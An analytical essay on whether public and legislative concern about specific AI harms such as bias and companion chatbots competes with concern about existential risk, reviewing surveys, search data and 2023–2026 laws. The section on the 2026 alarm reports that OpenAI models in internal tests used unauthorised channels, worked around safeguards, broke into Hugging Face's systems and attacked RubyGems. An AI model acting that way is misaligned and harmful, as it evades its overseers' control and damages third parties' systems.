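Sotis found that growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy, while growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment. Sotis proposes a "pyramid of worries", in which basic concerns such as the economy generally grow at the expense of those higher up.

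By analogy, worry about losing a job to AI could reduce worry about extinction even if worry about extinction had no effect on worry about jobs. The familiar distraction argument would then be false, but the reversed one would be true. The polls don't show that this happens with AI, since they covered the environment, the economy, safety, social issues and immigration.

### What headlines about extinction do

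The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and divided them into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as an existential risk. The second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

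Participants then judged various outcomes on up to three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi measured only capability, among 3,000 Americans. They then realised that the question about capability might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured those two in Study 2, that May, among 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In Study 3, in June, they measured all three among 4,800 Americans.

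The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. With 69 hypotheses, some could look true by chance, so they also calculated adjusted P-values. A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment makes a chance result less likely to count as statistically significant. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

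| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
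| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Ratings rose by 0.28 points for existential risks and 0.18 for immediate risks, a displacement ratio of about −0.6 in this reversed direction. So the clearest result for immediate risks is spillover, though Study 3 found a smaller increase that could easily be due to chance.

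The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the awkward result. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which fits the distraction argument. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a result this close to the threshold is not evidence of no effect.

Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and the unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is well outside the range. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat. Its participants were all American and rated every statement, while half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant there rated one statement of each kind. The Study 2 result could be luck, or it could reflect one of these differences.

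In Study 3, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risk is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That claim is easier to defend than the article's title. Reading five headlines once is very different from living through months of coverage, and a person can rate two risks highly and still spend all their time on one.

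The main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no estimate of whether headlines about immediate harms lowered readers' ratings of existential risks, which is the most relevant comparison here. One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms, and a chart shows how that group rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers could estimate the effect.

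### Asking about bias first

Daniel Friedrich ran a more direct but very small test in 2023, as a four-week student project for a course on AI governance. He surveyed 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which subject they thought about first. If worry about bias displaces worry about safety, people who start with bias should show less concern about safety.

Friedrich's *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* found that starting with either AI safety or bias did not lower people's concern about the other. Friedrich measured how significant people thought each problem was, and how far they supported policies and research funding to address it. The only significant effect was a modest increase in support for policies against bias among people who started with AI safety (β = 0.23).

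Friedrich concludes that the two causes support each other in public communication, but his survey is too small to show that worry about specific harms supports worry about general safety. If he split the sample evenly, about 41 people answered the questions in each order. A comparison of that size would often miss a difference smaller than about six-tenths of a standard deviation, and a much smaller effect would still matter if it held across a whole country. The participants were also students, who may have firmer views on AI than most people.

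Friedrich also found that people who worried more about safety tended to worry more about bias. The correlation was 0.28, but in a sample of 82 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. The Argentine farmers, by contrast, had shown a strong negative correlation between their worries about politics and climate. Even a solid positive correlation would not settle whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. Some people distrust technology in general and will worry about both problems, and a bias scandal could still shift their worry from safety to bias.

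### The alarm of spring 2023

Surveys can't show how people respond to weeks of news coverage of a subject. The spring of 2023 was something like a natural experiment, because the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction suddenly made existential risk prominent. Again, this tests how attention to general risk affects concern about specific harms.

Google searches for many specific subjects rose afterwards, but interest in AI as a whole was growing too. A simple causal model can account for this. It assumes that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in, say, algorithmic bias, and that nothing else affects both. If so, any link that remains after subtracting the influence of general interest must be the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in algorithmic bias.

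The table shows the model's results for searches from January 2022 onwards. The middle column shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in searches about existential risk, with a 95% interval. The last column shows how searches actually changed between the months just before the alarm and the months after it. Both columns are in standard deviations.

| Search subject | Estimated effect of existential risk | Actual change |
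|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

The Algorithmic Justice League is a campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini, and Bender is a prominent critic of the AI industry. The alarm seems to have increased interest in both the League and Bender and reduced interest in copyright, though many people who search for "copyright" have no interest in AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its interval narrowly excludes zero. These effects are small. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would move a subject from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile.

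The estimates depend on an assumption that is surely false. If a big copyright lawsuit happened to begin in a quiet month for news about extinction, the model would count the coincidence as evidence of displacement. Searches about copyright rose more than those for any other subject in the table, and if the estimate for copyright is right, they would have risen even further without the alarm.

Other records from 2023 give no clear sign of displacement either:

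- Critics who focus on present harms gained followers on Twitter faster during the alarm. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump.
- In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, however, so this one may reflect decisions from before the alarm.
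- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and discrimination.

Environmental politics has a longer record on this question. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and harms people now, while many of the worst effects of climate change lie ahead. Over the past three decades, as climate change became a dominant environmental cause, the share of deaths from air pollution fell in richer countries. It might have fallen faster if campaigners had cared less about the climate. The comparison with AI is also loose, because many people who worry about AI's present harms reject existential risk altogether,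 whereas few people who care about the present effects of climate change dismiss its future ones.

### Which worries move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people worry about extinction from AI but do nothing about it. To find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

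Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth of six themes.

Inequality, the theme closest to racial bias, was also among the least persuasive, so the result does not clearly favor specific harms over general ones. The test suggests that if any issue competes with alignment for the public's sympathy, it is unemployment or child safety. But a person who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one of them the least compelling, so a low score doesn't show that messages about jobs make anyone less worried about extinction.

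Each theme also had only three messages. One strange message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental-health theme. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better, though probably not well enough to beat the messages about jobs.

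Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public against the risks of AI, and they wrote the paper to help campaigners choose a strategy. They want to use everyday harms to build support for general rules, but they say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act. Their finding that such warnings fail with most other people is unwelcome to their own side, which makes it somewhat more believable.

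Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious difficulty for this account, since it frightened people with mass death and still changed public opinion. They reply that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This may be right, but they did not test it.

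Polls are more encouraging about public concern over extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. So about as many people said they were concerned about the general danger as about the specific ones. They also ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment, which suggests that none of these worries was a top concern.

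Some audiences do respond to the argument about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues had used the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an example of a message too stark to work. In March 2026 the book was the subject of a public event at Harvard, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after it. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Afterwards, 96% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

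The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and Nate Soares co-wrote the book. Agreeing with a statement is also much easier than lobbying a politician. Still, the event suggests that newcomers can take in the argument when someone has time to explain it, which a one-line message in an online survey doesn't allow. The message test was also run about a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the news, so its results may be out of date.

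Google searches provide the most suggestive evidence that a specific harm can help a general cause. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Britain's summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including the teenager Adam Raine's. Trippenbach and colleagues think such stories are easy to remember and any parent can imagine being in the same position.

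This evidence comes from one episode and doesn't account for other news at the time. It does concern the direction of influence that most of the research neglects, and it looks like spillover. But the people searching wanted to know about regulation, and a parent who wants to keep chatbots away from teenagers may have no interest in alignment.

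## Have lawmakers traded one concern for the other?

Surveys of the public don't show what happens in government. Arvind Narayanan made this point in 2025, when he responded to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. He admitted that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", which he had dropped more than a year earlier, and distinguished two versions of it. Hoes and Gilardi tested the version about individuals' opinions. The other is about advocacy coalitions, the loose alliances of campaigners and experts that influence policy. A coalition can lose a vote, or a clause in a bill, without anyone changing their opinion.

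Narayanan thought that events had not supported the second version either. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, though they were mostly unwilling to work together. He was withdrawing only the familiar claim about existential risk, not the reverse claim that concern with specific harms crowds out attention to general safety. If the reverse claim is true anywhere, it is most likely true in lawmaking, because legislatures run out of time.

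### Why bills compete

Bills compete for scarce hearings, calendar time and votes. California's lawmakers considered 96 AI-related bills in 2026, and fewer than half passed both chambers, according to the *Weekly Updates* (2026) of the legislative tracker MultiState. A sponsor who is short of votes may also give up one provision to save another, and a legislator who has just voted for one AI law can tell voters that the legislature has dealt with the subject.

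The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu turned this intuition into a theory. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that interest groups, news media, the public and policymakers can each handle only a few issues, so a new issue gets onto the agenda by pushing another off. The limit is tightest where policymakers divide a budget. Zhu's model describes how concern about one issue changes from week to week:

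change in concern = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

Here M is recent news coverage of the issue and Q is the share of people who care most about rival issues, so the first term represents people the coverage wins over. N is coverage of the rivals and P is the share of people who already care most about the issue, so the second term represents people the issue loses to its rivals. If issues compete, b and c are both positive.

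Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls beginning in June 1990, using the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. News about the deficit drew concern away from the war, and vice versa. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about their effect on the economy. Zhu still regarded competition as the rule. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park later found displacement in South Korean news, blogs and tweets after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014.

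The recession is the more interesting precedent for AI because war news led reporters to the economy, and a story about a biased model may similarly lead them to ask what else its developers don't understand. Zhu also argued that policymakers' agendas are zero-sum, which is the claim that matters most for AI law, but the test covered only the news and the public.

### The executive order and the summit of 2023

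Biden's order addressed both concerns, covering bias and requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Each coalition got something, which supports Narayanan's view. But this was an easy test of that view, because an executive order needs no floor time or majority in Congress. It is also easy to undo. Both concerns lost out when President Trump rescinded Biden's framework early in his second term, a move recounted in The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026).

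Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 chose general safety over bias, which it left mainly to other bodies. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition had a section on bias in the same chapter as its sections on unreliable systems and loss of control. The February 2026 edition kept sections on reliability and loss of control but dropped the one on bias.

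This looks like the familiar displacement of a specific harm, but the 2026 edition dropped bias as part of a general narrowing that also removed its predecessor's separate sections on privacy, copyright and the environment. A scientific review also has no power over laws, so officials can still regulate biased hiring tools, though they can no longer cite a current chapter on bias from the most prominent international report.

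### What American states passed

Congress has passed very little on AI, so state legislatures supply a much larger sample. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state laws on AI in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Of the 2025 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Most of these 67 laws target sexual images.

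*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) examined a narrower set of 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. In its classification, bills on high-stakes automated decisions, the kind most concerned with discrimination, made up 11.7%, and bills on employment made up 9.6%. Chatbots accounted for 3.8% and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for 2.9%. These shares are consistent with concern about discrimination crowding out attention to general safety, but they don't establish it on their own.

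What happened to the bills suggests that lawmakers have not traded one concern for the other. Of the 24 bills on discrimination in high-stakes decisions, 19 never got past introduction, and no state passed a new stand-alone law of this kind. California and New York both passed frontier safety laws, though there were only six or seven such bills nationwide.

The table compares the two years. Its totals and chatbot figures come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, as reported in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The deepfake figures come from MultiState and, for 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026).

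| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 | 109 by 1 July |
| Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination | Dozens of bills, all failed | Colorado cut back its law |
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws | 14 laws by 1 July |
| Deepfakes | 67 laws | 188 bills by March |
| Frontier models | 2 laws | Illinois passed an audit law; Connecticut protected whistleblowers |

Counts like these depend heavily on definitions. The Free State Foundation found 22 chatbot bills in March 2026, while Brennen found more than 100 by July, and four months can hardly explain the gap. But the trackers agree on the direction. Laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners spread quickly after several teenagers' suicides, while Brennen describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection".

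So the clearest change in the states was from one specific harm to another. By July, companion-chatbot laws had risen from two to fourteen, while frontier-model laws had apparently fallen from two to one. If the rush to regulate chatbots caused that drop, the displacement ratio was about 0.08, or one frontier law lost for every twelve chatbot laws gained. California's legislature then made up for the loss before the autumn by passing two more bills on auditing frontier models.

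Party control also makes it unlikely that chatbot laws displaced frontier laws. Eight of the fourteen states with new chatbot laws had Republican governors and legislatures, but frontier laws have advanced only in states run by Democrats. Nebraska and Idaho would probably not have passed frontier laws even if they had ignored chatbots.

Some protection against discrimination also survived. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reports that new employment laws go beyond disclosure and require audits and steps to prevent discrimination. Its main example, Colorado's rewritten law, which it calls one of the year's most significant, actually removed such duties. But New York's Senate passed a bill requiring independent audits of high-risk systems for discrimination, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and several states stopped health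 insurers from letting AI alone deny a claim.

### How Colorado gave up its discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 act, the broadest state law against algorithmic discrimination, never came into force. It would have covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects.

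The legislature first postponed the act to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then set up a working group, which recommended a weaker version in March. The proposal removed formal risk programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the state's attorney general when something went wrong (Cooley, 2026). The Senate approved the rewrite by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Alston & Bird, 2026).

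From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision, and must offer a human review if the decision goes against them. A rejected applicant will therefore learn that software was involved, but can't tell from a single rejection whether it ranks Black applicants lower. Companies no longer have to check for that beforehand.

To explain the retreat, Engine, which lobbies for startups and wanted lighter rules, points to a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined and to a court order that paused enforcement. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026), who wanted stronger rules, blames the more than 150 industry lobbyists who apparently worked to weaken the act. Despite their opposing views on regulation, neither attributes the retreat to worry about catastrophe.

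In the same session, Colorado passed laws on chatbot safety, AI in mental health therapy and AI in health insurance, but no law on frontier AI. Legislators who had lost confidence in a broad rule were still willing to pass narrow ones. General safety didn't gain the attention that discrimination lost, and there is no sign that the discrimination act had been blocking general safety legislation.

### California's second attempt

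California is a better test of delay because one governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both kinds of bill. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed laws on both concerns: SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, and SB 53, a frontier AI law by the senator who had written SB 1047.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties also depend on company size. According to Center Forward (2026), the law requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It took effect in January 2026.

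SB 53 came after a delay and dropped two of SB 1047's requirements, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Gluck and colleagues link these omissions to complaints that the duties were technically difficult and would hinder open-source development. They also suggest that legislators had become wary of complicated technical mandates. Newsom had raised the dangers of smaller AI systems in his veto message, but SB 53 doesn't cover those systems. It makes lighter demands on the same large developers. We would expect this if the main obstacle in 2024 was the burden on industry, and concern for people harmed by smaller systems was at most a secondary reason.

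In April 2026, a university student who had interviewed safety researchers complained in The Progressive that companies in California may have fifteen days to report a catastrophe, and that no public body has the power to shut down the system that caused it.

### A federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) describes the order's three main tools. A task force would challenge state laws in court, federal agencies would review laws that restrict AI's growth, and states that did not comply could lose federal money.

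The order is the best evidence in American lawmaking that concern with bias can endanger general safety. It singles out Colorado for supposedly forcing developers "to embed ideological bias within models" (Cooley, *Showdown*, 2025), and it treats rules against algorithmic discrimination as forcing companies to alter "truthful outputs" (ZwillGen, *Artificial Intelligence*). But states risk lawsuits and lost funding over any law that officials find too burdensome, which could include laws on frontier models. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration has named New York's frontier law alongside Colorado's and called both "woke".

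The frontier laws might have been a little safer if Colorado had never passed its act, because the administration would have had one less example to use against the states. But it would probably have found another. Republican senators had already tried to stop state AI laws earlier in 2025, and the administration also argued that regulation would slow innovation and help China.

The order also had less effect than intended. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for naming burdensome laws. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) says that the order probably contributed to the Colorado lawsuit but that the Justice Department had not otherwise acted. Illinois passed its frontier AI law despite the order.

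Federal pressure may also have discouraged some states from passing AI laws. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Some of the drop is unrelated to federal pressure, since Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years. Brennen checked whether states with more federal broadband money at stake had held back. States without new AI laws did have more at stake on average, $920.9 million against $742.2 million, but the difference reverses if California is counted among the states with new laws.

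The order exempted child safety from the federal campaign against state laws, and Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to concentrate on chatbots. The campaign may even have helped general safety in Democratic states, where Brennen and colleagues think the earlier push for a ban on state AI laws "kick-started" efforts including New York's frontier law. They also attribute part of the move away from discrimination bills to the administration's opposition to diversity programmes. If they are right, the same federal campaign weakened laws on bias and strengthened the case for laws on catastrophe, and the result could easily be mistaken for legislators trading one concern for the other.

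### Europe postpones one protection and adds another

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both concerns. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Separate duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or for judging who can get a loan. These duties include checking the data behind a system for bias. For hiring and credit systems, they were due to begin in August 2026.

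The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, for systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated sexual images of children. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month.

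A Black applicant in Paris or Berlin therefore waits longer for protection from a biased hiring tool, while a teenager whose classmates make fake nude pictures gets help sooner. Duties on frontier models were already in force, so at the end of 2026 Europe regulates general risks more fully than discrimination by high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and because it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation, so the delay is not evidence that concern about general risks displaced concern about discrimination.

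Europe and the American states thus moved in a similar way from very different starting points. Many businesses object to a broad duty to prevent discrimination because thousands of ordinary firms would have to examine their software, whereas few people defend the nudification apps that lawmakers want to ban. This difference in opposition may explain the pattern better than competition between concerns about bias and extinction does.

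### The alarm of 2026

General safety became an urgent political subject in the summer of 2026. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, worked around their safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another service, RubyGems, two months earlier (cited in Wimbish and Dayen, 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*).

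Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that AI could kill everyone within about a decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee still at the company, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed.

Members of Congress had proposed several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the main ones as they stood in mid-September.

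| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (July) | Jay Obernolte, Republican; Lori Trahan, Democrat | Require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu, Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems |
| Superintelligence ban (announced September) | Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat | Permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities |
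| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced September) | Josh Gottheimer, Democrat; Mike Lawler, Republican | Have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents |

None of these bills is about bias, and three have sponsors from both main parties. They still faced obstacles immediately. Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one working week left before it recessed for the midterm elections.

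States moved faster. According to *Weekly Updates*, California's two bills set up organisations to verify frontier models independently and require auditors to register by 2029. Newsom also ordered officials to have the verification system ready by May 2027. Illinois passed its law in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face became a national issue. The law requires outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, though it had opposed earlier bills of this kind.

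Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* concludes that the panic produced little legislation. That is fair to Congress but too harsh on the states. Attention to catastrophe did not stop states from addressing specific harms. By the end of September, California Governor Gavin Newsom had also signed a law requiring human review before an employer fires someone on an AI system's recommendation, along with rules on AI in medicine and law and on notice of layoffs caused by AI.

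### Did years of work on specific harms delay this response?

The best argument that concern with specific harms delays general safety laws comes from Congress. Before 2026, its only major law specifically about AI was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with sexual deepfakes and other intimate images shared without consent. The next bill to make progress, the GUARD Act, was also about a specific harm and would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

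The GUARD Act's sponsors, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, also have a bill on general risk, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describes the GUARD Act as the most likely of that spring's AI bills to become law. The article lists twelve co-sponsors for the GUARD Act and only one, Blumenthal, for the bill on frontier models.

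Here two senators pursued both concerns, and their chatbot bill went further than their bill on frontier models. But the chatbot bill displaced the frontier bill only if the committee would otherwise have advanced the frontier bill, which seems doubtful. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to both bills, points out that the frontier bill could let the government nationalise a company's technology. A proposal that drastic had powerful opponents whatever else was on the committee's agenda.

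If specific harms had been using up Congress's capacity to pass AI laws, we would expect more laws about those harms. But Congress has passed no general law against algorithmic discrimination. It also had the capacity to pass a general AI safety law through most of 2024 and 2025, and didn't pass one.

Lawmakers' earlier work on specific harms may have prepared them to address catastrophic risk. Colorado's original act relied on risk assessments and incident reports, and so does SB 53. New York's Senate chose independent audits to address discrimination, and Illinois chose them for catastrophic risk. A legislator who has spent two years arguing about what an auditor should see in a hiring system has less to learn about auditing a frontier model. But regulators used similar tools in finance and aviation long before AI, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one kind of AI law inspired the other.

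The 2026 bills appear to have grown mostly out of earlier work on general safety. California could act within weeks because it already had SB 53 and the expert report Newsom commissioned after his veto, which recommended outside evaluation. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft AI bill in June. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising a safety bill they had introduced in 2023. Klobuchar had also campaigned against deepfakes after becoming the subject of one, so at least one important sponsor worked on both concerns throughout.

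A legislature with room for few AI bills can address both concerns in one law, as Connecticut did in 2026 after twice failing to pass a broad AI bill. The law regulates chatbots, requires disclosure of AI in hiring and protects whistleblowers at frontier companies. It leaves out heavier duties on both specific harms and general safety, including risk assessments by frontier developers.

Work on specific harms may have taken some committee time away from general safety, but there is no recorded example of a frontier bill failing because a bias bill took its place. Industry lobbying, a hostile administration and widespread dislike of broad technical rules are the recurring obstacles, and they weakened both Colorado's discrimination act and SB 1047. The November elections may soon show how much these obstacles mattered. After Democrats won the governorship and the House in Texas, lawmakers there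 filed more than 30 AI bills for 2027, on reporting rogue AI incidents as well as on labelling AI content and algorithmic pricing.

### Do the new catastrophe bills neglect everyday harms?

Critics now raise the familiar worry that fear of general AI dangers draws attention away from specific harms. Wimbish and Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, argue that Coxon's warning set off a mass panic in which nobody can make sound policy, and that the government could use existing laws. They also suspect that AI companies want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money too fast. Truthout's writer thinks the real threat is the spread of ordinary, non-autonomous systems.

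A company's motives don't settle whether its warning is true, and existing laws on fraud or discrimination barely cover a model that breaks out of a test. But the critics have a stronger point about what catastrophe bills leave out. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would count an event as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American. The suicide of one teenager who had confided in a chatbot would fall far below this threshold, and in most cases so would a hiring tool that turned away thousands of Black applicants.

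A narrow law doesn't leave people with other problems worse off as long as other laws still protect them. Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, can remove that protection. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The wording matters because a clause that overrides state rules on "AI safety" might also override a chatbot law in Nebraska, whereas a clause limited to state rules on catastrophic risk would not.

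Lawmakers could avoid such gaps by organising the law around the interests it protects. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes starting from privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then working out what each company owes to the people affected. It discusses the Hugging Face break-in together with the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after heavy use of a chatbot. Under this approach, the law could address both discrimination and physical danger without requiring either to meet the threshold set for the other. Congress would still have to decide which duties to enact first.

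## Did linking AI safety with bias turn it into a partisan issue?

Even if bills on bias took little of lawmakers' time, concern with bias could have made one party less supportive of general safety. In the proposed mechanism, companies and officials begin to use "AI safety" for bias and diversity as well as for accidents and catastrophes. Conservatives who dislike diversity programmes come to dislike the term, and then stop supporting alignment research because it goes by the same name. This explanation fails if conservatives can distinguish general safety from work on bias, or if they would have opposed general safety rules anyway.

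Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out this argument in full in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), written just after Donald Trump's election victory. He blamed the Biden administration's habit of using every policy to advance all its other causes. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and advises developers to consult environmental groups and affected communities, among many others. Colorado's discrimination act and SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, both drew on it.

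Ball thought this approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, though he offered no polling to support this. Some Republicans wanted to abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST in 2023. Ball himself wanted the government to study alignment and interpretability.

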